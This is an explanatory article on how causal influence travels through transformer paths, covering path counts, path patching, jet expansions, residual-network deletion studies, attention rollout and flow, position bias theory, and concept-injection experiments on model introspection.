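# Which paths through a transformer carry causal influence: path counts, attribution, patching and ablation

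## What a path is, and what it means for a path to carry influence

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. It contains many small computing units, and most of them can pass their results to most later ones, so information can take an enormous number of routes from any word of the prompt to the prediction. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has several methods for finding which routes matter for a given prediction. Each method requires choosing how to draw the network and what change to compare against, and a result under one choice may not hold under another.

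### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and numbers their positions. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a common test case in this research, has 12 layers.

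Each layer contains a set of attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small) followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

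Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector they read, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 without any component in between taking part. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

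The causal mask lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Paths also run only from lower layers to higher ones. The blogger nostalgebraist explains this second limit in *information flow in transformers* with the prompt "Fido is a", which should continue with "dog". The word "a" alone doesn't suggest a dog, so the computation at "a" has to get information from "Fido". In the first layer, it can get only what the model has computed about "Fido" in isolation. The upper layers have computed much richer results at "Fido", and during word-by-word generation those results are already in memory. The lower layers at "a" still can't use them, because each layer reads only what is available to the same layer at earlier positions. This restriction lets the model process all positions of a training text in parallel.

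Layer normalisation complicates the additive picture. Before a component reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector. If one head writes something different, the factor changes for everything else in the sum. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations because, up to a variable scaling, one can merge it into the neighbouring weights. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) deals with a harder case, the Gemma-3 models, which normalise the summed output of a layer's heads. It computes the scale from the complete sum and applies it to each head's part, so that the parts add up to the true total for a recorded run. This method does not predict how the scale would change if a head had written something else.

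### Where a head reads and what it moves

An attention head does two jobs with separate weights. At each position it computes a query from the vector there, and it compares that query with a key from every position it may read. The better the match, the larger the attention weight. It also computes a value vector at each position, mixes the values in proportion to the attention weights, and writes the result to the stream:

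A(i, j) = softmax over j of (query at i · key at j) / √d

output at i = W_O × Σ_j A(i, j) × (value at j)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, W_O is the head's output matrix, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while the values and output matrix determine what it moves from those positions.

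An earlier component can thus affect a head in two ways. It can supply the content the head copies, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition. It can also change where the head attends, by altering its queries (Q-composition) or its keys (K-composition).

GPT-2 small has a well-known example of both. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". At the last position, a few heads that they named Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" (with an average attention probability of 0.59) and copy the name into the output. Another group, the S-Inhibition Heads, attends to the second "John" and writes into the Name Mover Heads' queries, which turns their attention away from both occurrences of "John". The route from the second "John" through an S-Inhibition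 Head affects the answer even though its role is not to supply a name, and looking only at where the Name Mover Heads attend would miss it.

Steering attention through keys matters just as much in the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in the text, then at the next "Durs" the head attends back to "ley" and copies it. It finds the right position because a head in the layer below has already marked each position with the token before it, which changes the keys.

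Freezing attention separates content routes from steering routes. This means running the model, recording every attention pattern, and running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model without MLPs, and with normalisation set aside, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens, so the contributions of the content routes add up. Holding the patterns fixed also removes steering from the analysis. Steering has been studied less than content. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the features that components write into tokens and that cause a later head to attend to them, and they note how little earlier work had connected such features to attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) is motivated by the same gap. Its test case is a single trained head that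 must use its queries and keys to find the right token and its value and output weights to decode what that token holds.

### Nodes, edges and paths

To define paths precisely, researchers represent the model as a computation graph. A node is a part of the computation, such as an embedding, a head, an MLP or the output. An edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output is an input to the second. A path is a chain of edges from an input token to the output. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the states of the residual stream as nodes and the operations on the stream as edges.

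A very small network is enough to show how the methods differ. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a running sum. With simple numbers filled in, it reads:

y = x + f0(x) + f1(x + f0(x))

f0(x) = 0.5x

f1(z) = max(0, z − 1.2)

The input x plays the part of an embedding and the sums play the part of the residual stream. The second layer, f1, outputs nothing until its input passes 1.2, a crude version of the nonlinearity in an MLP. There is only one position and no attention, so every route carries content. The network has four paths:

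| Path | Route |
|---|---|
| Direct | x → y |
| Through f0 | x → f0 → y |
| Through f1 | x → f1 → y |
| Through f0 then f1 | x → f0 → f1 → y |

Even here, the list of paths depends on how the function is drawn. Treating the sum x + f0(x) as a single block reduces the four paths to two, while splitting f0 into two halves of 0.25x each increases them to six. The function returns the same y for any x in all three cases.

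Real models can be divided into nodes in many more ways. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) say that the researcher chooses the level of detail before any experiment. The nodes can be whole heads and MLPs, separate queries, keys and values, individual neurons, or a separate node for each token position. They add that the choice of edges determines which effects count as direct. Because of the residual stream, most researchers connect components even when their layers are far apart. If a researcher connected only neighbouring layers, the same influence would count as indirect.

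*Circuit Condensation* gives the graph of GPT-2 small 2,041 edges, while Conmy and colleagues give it about 32,000. A hand count explains the difference. The heads of a layer can read from the embedding and from 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) in each earlier layer. If the heads of a layer share one input, that makes 870 edges over the 12 layers. The inputs to the MLPs add 1,014 and the inputs to the final output 157, for a total of 2,041. If every head has its own query, key and value inputs, each layer has 36 head inputs instead of one, so the 870 edges become 31,320 and the total becomes 32,491. The larger graph also separates routes that carry content between two layers from routes that steer attention. In the smaller graph, both kinds of route between the same two layers run along the same edge, so they cannot be distinguished by any score on that edge. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying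 in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the same refinement turns the query and key computations into nodes and increases a small transformer's edge count from 15 to 23.

Neurons are even smaller units. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, can score a head or MLP as a whole, or score each MLP neuron and each channel of a head's output separately. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives the usual reason for using these smaller units, which is that a single head often mixes several unrelated functions.

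Treating token positions separately makes the graph much larger. Kervadec and colleagues give every head a separate edge for each pair of positions, which produces 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges for a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. Graphs that merge positions need less compute, but they can hide an edge that matters a great deal at two positions if its positive score at one cancels its negative score at the other. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task with and without this cancellation. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings from different samples of prompts.

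### Influence as the result of a change

A path carries influence if changing what travels along it changes the output. Testing this requires a reference input, which is the prompt under study, and usually a counterfactual input, an altered prompt that supplies the replacement values. It also requires a metric, the number whose change is measured, and an exact statement of what the intervention changes and what it leaves alone. In the running example, the reference is x = 1. Then f0 gives 0.5, the sum entering f1 is 1.5, f1 gives 0.3, and y = 1.8. The counterfactual is x = 0, which gives y = 0. The metric is y, so the paths together must account for a difference of 1.8.

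The claim that a path matters is incomplete until all of these are specified, and the choice of counterfactual can change the answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-" with various numbers for N. The model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they replaced one head's input with noise, that fell to 82.5%. When they instead fed the head a prompt with a different number, it was 88.0%. They guess that the head helps register that a number is present, which is information that noise destroys but a different number preserves. Whether the head matters therefore depends on whether one is asking about the presence of a number or its value.

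The choice of metric also leaves out some paths by design. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference between the two names, which averaged 3.56 in favour of the right one. A head that raised the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally would not change this difference, however much it changed the logits of other tokens. Their counterfactual prompts used three unrelated names in the same sentence frames, which removes the single right answer but keeps the grammar. These choices focus the experiment on how the model picks between the names rather than on how it predicts that a name should come next.

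A path's measured effect also depends on what the other paths carry during the test. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a layer outputs roughly −x, which almost cancels the x that arrives by the direct path. Changing either path alone changes the output, but changing both together has almost no effect. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, describe the general case in terms of contexts. With k paths, each of the other k − 1 can carry its original value or its replacement, so a path's effect can be measured in 2^(k−1) contexts, and in a nonlinear network the results can differ. The running example has four paths, so each path has eight contexts. Path patching, which estimates what causal theory calls path-specific effects, has to use one of them.

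A possible path is one that the architecture allows, whatever the weights. A path is realised if altering it changes the output for a stated input, comparison and metric. The graph alone is enough to list the possible paths, but which of them are realised depends on the trained weights and the inputs. In the running example, suppose the reference is x = 0.6 instead of 1 and the counterfactual is still 0. Whichever paths one changes, the sum entering f1 is then at most 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1.2, so f1 outputs zero. Both paths through f1 are therefore possible but not realised. At x = 1 the sum passes the threshold and f1 adds 0.3 to the output. Both paths feed the same sum, and how much of the 0.3 is attributed to each depends on the method of measurement.

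## How many paths there are, and why the number does not measure influence

In the running example, a path from x enters or skips f0, then enters or skips f1, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 paths. A network of n such blocks, each adding its output to a running sum, has 2^n paths. Transformers have far more, but experiments that compare path counts with measured effects suggest that most paths contribute little.

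### Counting the routes

Consider first the paths that stay at one token position. In each layer, such a path can go through any one of the H heads (a head can attend to its own position) or skip them all, which makes H + 1 options. It can then enter the MLP or skip it. Over L layers:

paths at one position = (2(H + 1))^L

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the count is 26^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16.

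Other paths move between positions. Suppose information has to travel m positions to the right through L attention layers. Each layer can move it any distance, including zero, as long as the distances add up to m. To count the ways of splitting the journey, picture m dots in a row with L − 1 dividers placed among them. The dots between two dividers are the positions that the information crosses in one layer. The number of arrangements is:

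ways to split m positions over L layers = C(m + L − 1, L − 1)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two layers and two positions there are three paths: both steps in the first layer, both in the second, or one in each. With 12 layers and 100 positions there are about 4.7 × 10^14. The number grows with distance, so early tokens have more paths to the end of a prompt than recent ones. Some theories of position bias start from this fact.

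This formula counts only the positions the information can occupy after each layer, and the choice of heads and MLPs multiplies the total. In GPT-2 small, a layer that moves the information to another position must use one of its 12 heads. A layer that leaves it in place has 13 options, the 12 heads and the residual connection. In both cases, the MLP doubles the number of options. For a distance of 100 positions, the combinations add up to about 1.9 × 10^31 paths.

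### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

These counts would be easier to interpret if the output were a sum with one term for each path. In a linear network it is. Suppose that f1 in the running example were simply 0.4z. Then:

y = (1 + 0.4)(1 + 0.5)x = x + 0.5x + 0.4x + 0.2x

The four terms are the four paths. At x = 1 they contribute 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 2.1.

Elhage and colleagues apply the same step to transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. Once they freeze the attention patterns, each head is a linear operation that moves vectors between positions in fixed proportions and multiplies them by a fixed matrix. A two-layer model, with normalisation set aside, becomes:

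logits = W_U × (I + sum of layer-2 heads) × (I + sum of layer-1 heads) × W_E × tokens

W_E turns tokens into embeddings, W_U turns the final stream into logits, and I passes the stream on unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for the direct path, one for each head acting alone, and one for each pair of heads in different layers. With 12 heads per layer, that is 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. The paper calls the pairs virtual attention heads, because each pair behaves like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. For example, two heads in sequence that each attend to the previous token act as one head that attends two tokens back.

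With an MLP, the output is no longer an exact sum of path terms, because the MLP's activation function is not linear. For example, at x = 1 the original f1, which has a threshold of 1.2, receives 1 from the direct connection and 0.5 from f0. Applying f1 to each part separately gives f1(1) = 0 and f1(0.5) = 0, so the four path terms add up to 1.5. The real output is 1.8, because the two parts together exceed the threshold and f1(1.5) = 0.3. Layer normalisation causes a similar difficulty.

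Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, keep the sum over paths and add a remainder to make it exact. Their tool is the jet, a Taylor expansion cut off at some chosen order. It approximates a function near a base point from the function's value and derivatives there. When a second block reads the sum of two parts, x0 from the embedding and x1 from the first block, they expand the second block around each part in turn and mix the results:

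block 2 at (x0 + x1) = w0 × (expansion around x0) + w1 × (expansion around x1) + remainder

The weights w0 and w1 are nonnegative and sum to one. The first term represents the path that enters block 2 directly, and the second represents the path that goes through block 1 first. Repeating the step at every later block and at the final conversion to logits produces 2^L path terms for L blocks, plus one overall remainder.

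Using more derivatives in the expansion does not necessarily make the remainder vanish, because the base points can be far from the block's actual input. Chen and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to rewrite a model rather than to approximate it. They report that in their experiments on GPT, Llama and OLMo models, the remainder was often small and the expanded logits pointed in almost the same direction as the originals.

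In the running example, the result depends on what counts as a part. The function f1 is flat at both 1 and 0.5, so the first-order expansions around those points are zero and the whole 0.3 is in the remainder. If we instead treat the threshold as a third part, the block applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to 1 + 0.5 − 1.2. The expansions around 1 and 0.5 then each give exactly 0.3. This agrees with the paper's result that networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU have exact first-order expansions.

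The division between the two paths is still arbitrary. Equal weights assign 0.15 to each path through f1, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 assign 0.27 and 0.03. Neither choice leaves a remainder. A sum over paths can therefore be exact, even in a nonlinear network, without each term having a single correct size.

### Removing paths by length

The two-layer expansion contains many more pairs of heads than single heads, so the pairs might matter together even if each one is weak. Elhage and colleagues tested this by removing all paths that go through more than a given number of heads. Computing every term separately would become exponentially slower with depth. Their procedure needs only one extra run of the model for each path length:

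1. Run the model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits. Record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Those earlier outputs came from heads that read nothing except the embeddings, so the logits now include the direct path and all paths through one head. Record the loss.
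4. Repeat step 3. Each further run lets in paths that go through one more head.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the effect of adding paths of that length.

The virtual heads in the two-layer model had what Elhage and colleagues called a "pretty small marginal effect", although with 12 heads per layer they would outnumber all the other terms by 144 to 25. Among the single heads, those in the second layer mattered most. The researchers concluded that the direct path and the single heads were the right place to start in a model of this size, but warned that virtual heads might matter more in larger ones.

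The procedure holds attention patterns fixed, so this result covers only the content that heads pass to each other. In every run, earlier heads still affect where the model's induction heads attend, which lets the induction heads continue repeated text. Variants of the procedure could isolate this effect, but the published test did not.

The running example has no attention to freeze, so the procedure applies directly to its two blocks. The successive runs give y = 1, then 1.5, then 1.8. The direct path gets 1, the paths through a single block get 0.5 (all of it from f0), and the path through both blocks gets 0.3. The 0.3 is questionable because f1 passes its threshold only by receiving x directly as well as the output of f0, yet the procedure assigns the entire result to the longer path. With the linear version of f1, the runs give 1, 1.9 and 2.1, which matches the expansion exactly.

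### Short and long paths in image networks

Five years earlier, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) had compared path counts with effects in residual image classifiers. Like transformers, these networks consist of blocks that add their outputs to a running sum. The study's main network had 110 layers arranged in 54 blocks, and therefore 2^54 paths, about 1.8 × 10^16. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

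The length of a path is the number of blocks it enters. One path enters no blocks, one enters all 54, and C(54, 27) paths enter half of them. Lengths follow a binomial distribution, like the number of tails in 54 coin tosses, and more than 95% of paths enter 19 to 35 blocks.

Veit and colleagues then damaged the trained network in three ways. First, they deleted one block at a time and left its skip connection in place. Each deletion removed half the paths, but the error rate hardly changed, except when they deleted one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance.

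The second test deleted several blocks at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. With 10 blocks gone it was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network. The paper puts the surviving share of paths at roughly one in a million, but 2^44 of the 2^54 paths remained, which is about one in a thousand. Deleting 20 blocks severely reduced accuracy even though 2^34 paths, about 17 billion, remained. The third test swapped blocks with each other, which creates paths that did not exist during training, and the error again rose smoothly.

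Path length helps explain why the network tolerated the first deletions. A path survives only if it avoids every deleted block, which a long path is less likely to do, so most of the lost paths are long. By the paper's formula, deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about 34% of the paths that go through 5 blocks and only about 0.04% of those that go through 27.

To find out which path lengths mattered during training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, which a training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. The gradient at a given input is exactly a sum over all 2^n paths, even in a nonlinear network. For each length k, they picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient back through those blocks and through only the skip connections of the others, and measured the gradient that reached the input. They did this 1,000 times per length. The gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially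 as k increased.

They then multiplied the average gradient at each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Each block contains two layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep in a 110-layer network. The total can peak far below the most common path length because each additional block weakens the gradient. For example, if every block reduced the gradient to a quarter of its size, the total would peak near 11 blocks, and over 95% of it would come from the same 5-to-17 range.

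This measurement adds up the sizes of the gradients and ignores their directions, so it misses any cancellation between paths. It also measures the training signal rather than a path's effect on the trained network's output. Veit and colleagues tested the first part of their claim by training a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which centres the path lengths at 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the network trained in full. The difference was not statistically significant, so the long paths were evidently unnecessary for training.

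The conference's referees preferred the experiments to the term "ensemble", which usually means a set of separate models whose predictions are combined. The published NIPS reviews (2016) include a complaint that the paper never defines it. One referee pointed out that the expansion into 2^n paths holds only for linear blocks. In a nonlinear network, the output is the sum of the input and one contribution per block, which makes n + 1 terms. In the running example, the three terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to the correct output of 1.8. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work on jets, also distinguishes the forward sum, whose number of terms grows linearly with depth, from the gradient paths, whose number grows exponentially.

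Another referee offered a simpler explanation for why the network tolerates deletions. Each block may add only a little to a large running sum, so losing one changes little. The referee reported confirming this in separate experiments. The referee also noted that the paths might all give nearly the same answer, in which case their number would not measure the variety of computations in the network. The deletion tests can't rule this out, but they do show that accuracy is not proportional to the number of paths left.

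### The argument from path counts to introspection

Path counts also appear in the debate over whether language models can report on their own internal states. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 post on X in which a writer known as Janus argues that language models can, in principle, access what they computed at earlier tokens. In Janus's argument, information that starts in an earlier internal state has to move up n layers and right m positions, in any order, so it has C(m + n, n) routes. This is the earlier formula with n = L − 1, since information that passes through L attention layers moves up L − 1 times between them.

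The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't depend on how large the number is. One open route from an earlier state would be enough to refute a claim of impossibility. The count also doesn't show whether a trained model uses any of these routes to describe its own states. For a 64-layer model and a distance of 1,000 positions, the formula gives more than 10^102 routes, whether the weights are trained or random. Janus leaves open how models use this freedom.

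To show that a model uses an earlier state, an experiment has to change that state and check whether the model's report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, which adds a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's residual stream and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The injection continued while the model was answering, so a report could depend on the current state as well as earlier ones.

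Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed that possibility in a test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. A transformer's KV cache stores the keys and values computed at earlier positions, and later positions read from it. The researchers fixed the text of the first exchange in a conversation and injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed that text. They then switched the injection off, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. The wording was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in that probability had to come through the cache.

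When the prompt just described the procedure, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how information can flow from earlier states, including the C(m + n, n) formula, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The comparison with a meaningless document is more useful for judging the path-count argument. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues about the study, reports that with filler text of the same length in tokens, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to only 4.8%. Both prompts had the same number of paths from the altered states to the answer, yet altering those states had a several times larger effect with the other prompt than with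 the filler.

Several checks suggest that the injection did more than push the model towards "yes". The shift was less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, and a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. When the researchers read the model's predictions from a late intermediate layer, it often picked the right concept from a list of nine, although it never identified cats or bread. But the shift reached 25.8 points on questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may reflect general uncertainty.

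The result also depends on the wording and the model. When the question asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the meaningless filler produced the highest accuracy of any condition, 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying the concept.

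Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore claim only that the model can report an intervention on its earlier states, not that it monitors its own thinking. They did not trace which heads or layers carried the information. Their experiment shows that at least some routes from the cached states to the answer carry causal influence for these prompts, but it does not estimate how many.

### What the count leaves out

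Training does not change the number of paths through a model, but it can change what the model does along them. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to detect injections emerges during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Training on preferences between pairs of answers could produce the ability, but training on example answers did not.

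The count also depends on how finely one divides the model. GPT-2 small computes the same function in every row of this table:

| Units that a path can enter or skip | Options per layer | Paths at one position |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 2 | 4,096 |
| Attention and MLP blocks | 2 × 2 | about 1.7 × 10^7 |
| Separate heads, and MLPs | 13 × 2 | about 9.5 × 10^16 |
| Separate query, key and value inputs of each head, and MLPs | 37 × 2 | about 2.7 × 10^22 |

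There may be good reasons to choose one row over another. The last row, for instance, separates steering from content. But the extra factor of almost 300,000 between the last two rows comes from a choice of notation.

The number of paths also doesn't show whether each path adds to the output or subtracts from it, or by how much. One of the NIPS reviewers compared the expansion of a residual network with the formula (1 + x1)(1 + x2)…(1 + xn), which has 2^n terms when multiplied out but is no more complicated as a result. If any of the x's is −1, the terms cancel in pairs and the product is zero. If there are 12 x's and each is 0.01, the product is about 1.127, and 13 of the 4,096 terms add up to 1.12.

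Finally, the paths share almost all of their parts. If each head is a node with a single input of its own, the 9.5 × 10^16 paths through GPT-2 small are made from only 11,611 edges. Each head lies on one path in 13, so changing one head's output alters about 7 × 10^15 paths at once. An experiment on that head alone can't separate their effects, and treating each path as a separate influence would count the same change quadrillions of times.

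## Predicting which token positions matter from the graph

Early tokens have more routes to the end of a prompt than recent ones, but a route carries little influence if the attention weights along it are small. Multiplying those weights gives the weight of the route, and adding the weights of all routes from a token predicts how much that token affects the output. This prediction doesn't require intervening on the model, and some versions need only the architecture. How closely it matches measured influence depends mostly on how it treats the residual connection.

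### From counting routes to weighting them

The running example has only one position, so this calculation needs a second example, with three tokens and two attention layers of one head each. Every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, so position 1 attends only to itself, position 2 gives a weight of 1/2 to each of positions 1 and 2, and position 3 gives 1/3 to each of the three positions. For now, the model has no MLPs or residual connection.

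Information from token 1 can reach position 3 in three ways:

- It moves to position 3 in the first layer and stays there, with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- It stops at position 2 after the first layer, with a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.
- It stays at position 1 and moves in the second layer, with a weight of 1 × 1/3 = 1/3.

The total is 11/18. Token 2 has two routes with a total weight of 5/18, and token 3 has one route with a weight of 2/18.

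Matrix multiplication does these sums for all pairs of positions at once. Let A(1) be the attention matrix of the first layer, with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position it reads from. For L layers:

rollout = A(L) × … × A(2) × A(1)

Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020. It multiplies the layers' attention matrices together, and the entry in row i and column j of the product is the total weight of all routes from token j to position i. If a layer has several heads, rollout usually averages their attention matrices first, so the result can't show which head carried the information.

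To include the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema replace each A with ½I + ½A, where I is the identity matrix. This assumes that half of what a position holds after a layer was already there and half came through attention. In the example, the weights become 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72. Token 3 moves from last place to first, and token 2 drops to last.

Giving attention a share of one half is a convention. If its share in each layer is λ instead, token 3 ranks first whenever λ is below about 0.59, and the middle token ranks last whenever λ is below about 0.71.

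Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the graph as a network of pipes. Each attention weight is the capacity of an edge, and a token's score is the largest flow that can pass from it to the output position. A route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge, and routes that share an edge must share its capacity. With a third layer in the example, token 1 would have six routes, but they would all have to enter position 3 through edges with a total capacity of 1.

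| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention routes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rollout, attention only | 11/18 | 5/18 | 2/18 |
| Rollout, half residual | 23/72 | 17/72 | 32/72 |
| Maximum flow, attention only | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximum flow, half residual | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The two methods rank the tokens in the same order here, but they rest on different assumptions. Rollout uses the full weight of a shared edge in every route that crosses it, which is correct for a linear network with fixed attention. Flow treats an edge's weight as a capacity that routes must share, but in a transformer any number of later components can read the same output without using it up.

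Both methods also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they leave out steering.

### Attention alone predicts that the first token takes over

In the attention-only example, token 1 has 61% of the weight after two layers and would have 99.95% after 12. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, for a wide class of attention patterns, the first token's rollout weight approaches 1 at every position as the number of layers grows.

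Their model has one head per layer, no residual connection and no MLPs. They assume that the query and key matrices stay below some fixed size and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded as layers are added. Softmax never outputs zero, so under these conditions every attention weight that the causal mask permits is at least some positive number ε. Every position gives at least ε to position 1 in each layer. Position 1 can read only itself, so weight that reaches it stays there. The weight of any later token j shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where t grows by one with each layer.

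The theorem describes a limit, and ε can be extremely small. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) gives a related proof in which ε is 1/(n × e^M), where n is the number of tokens and M caps how far apart the match scores can be. For 1,000 tokens and M = 10, the guaranteed reduction in token 2's weight after 80 layers is less than a thousandth of 1%. A real model may collapse much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

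Wu and colleagues obtain similar results for other masks. If each position can see only a fixed number of recent tokens, the weight still concentrates on the first token, but the guaranteed rate is slower when the window is narrow. If all positions can see a prefix of K tokens, the weight concentrates on those K tokens, and each keeps a share. These results match where real models have attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

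They also study position encodings, which tell a model how far apart tokens are. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from each match score in proportion to distance. The penalties along a route add up to the same total however the journey is divided among the layers, so every route over a distance d has roughly the same weight. The prediction is then the number of routes multiplied by that weight:

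weight at distance d ≈ constant × C(L − 1 + d, d) × e^(−sd)

Here s is the strength of the penalty. The first factor, the route count from the introspection argument, grows with distance while the second shrinks, and their product peaks near d = (L − 1)/(e^s − 1). For s = 0.8, the peak is about 9 positions back with 12 layers and 19 positions back with 24 layers. These distances are approximate because the formula holds only up to constant factors.

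To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks, each followed by a classifier, to find the label of a matching item among eight item-label pairs. Although the correct pair was equally likely to appear anywhere in the training sequences, the trained networks favoured earlier positions, and more strongly with more layers. The ALiBi-style penalty reduced this bias. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, reduced it less.

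Large pretrained models instead often use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". In the small networks, this U-shaped pattern appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions and the model had a position encoding. The training data may therefore be part of the cause. A purely architectural explanation also has to account for the influence of recent tokens, which disappears in the attention-only theory. Two later papers account for it by including the residual connection in the theory.

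### What the graph predicts before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, starts with untrained models. The queries and keys are random, so the match scores are close to zero and every position attends almost equally to everything it can see. The three-token example is a small version of this case. For n tokens and L attention layers without residual connections, the weight of token j at the last position is:

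C(n − 1, j − 1) × Σ from k = j to n of (−1)^(k − j) × C(n − j, k − j) / k^L

For token 1 in the example, this gives 1 − 2/4 + 1/9 = 11/18, as before.

Chowdhury then adds a residual connection with a constant attention share α. In a very long prompt, the weight becomes a spike at the last token plus a smooth curve over the rest. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length:

spike at the last token = (1 − α)^L

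curve at x = Σ from r = 1 to L of C(L, r) × α^r × (1 − α)^(L − r) × (ln 1/x)^(r − 1) / (r − 1)!

Here r is the number of layers in which a route uses attention. The spike comes from the single route that uses only residual connections. The terms with large r rise steeply towards the beginning of the prompt, so they favour early tokens.

The formula matches untrained models closely. Chowdhury measured the gradient of the output with respect to each input embedding in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.99, where 1 means an identical ordering. The profile was almost the same without RoPE, because rotating random vectors leaves them just as random. Untrained GPT-2 models also had a U-shaped profile.

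The paper makes a stronger claim about the middle of the prompt, which it calls a "factorial dead zone" because a factor of 1/(L − 1)! suppresses it. This factor comes from the formula without residual connections. For 24 layers and a token halfway through the prompt, that formula gives a density of about 8 × 10^−27. With a residual connection and α = 1/2, the density is about 10^−4, which is still low but 22 orders of magnitude higher.

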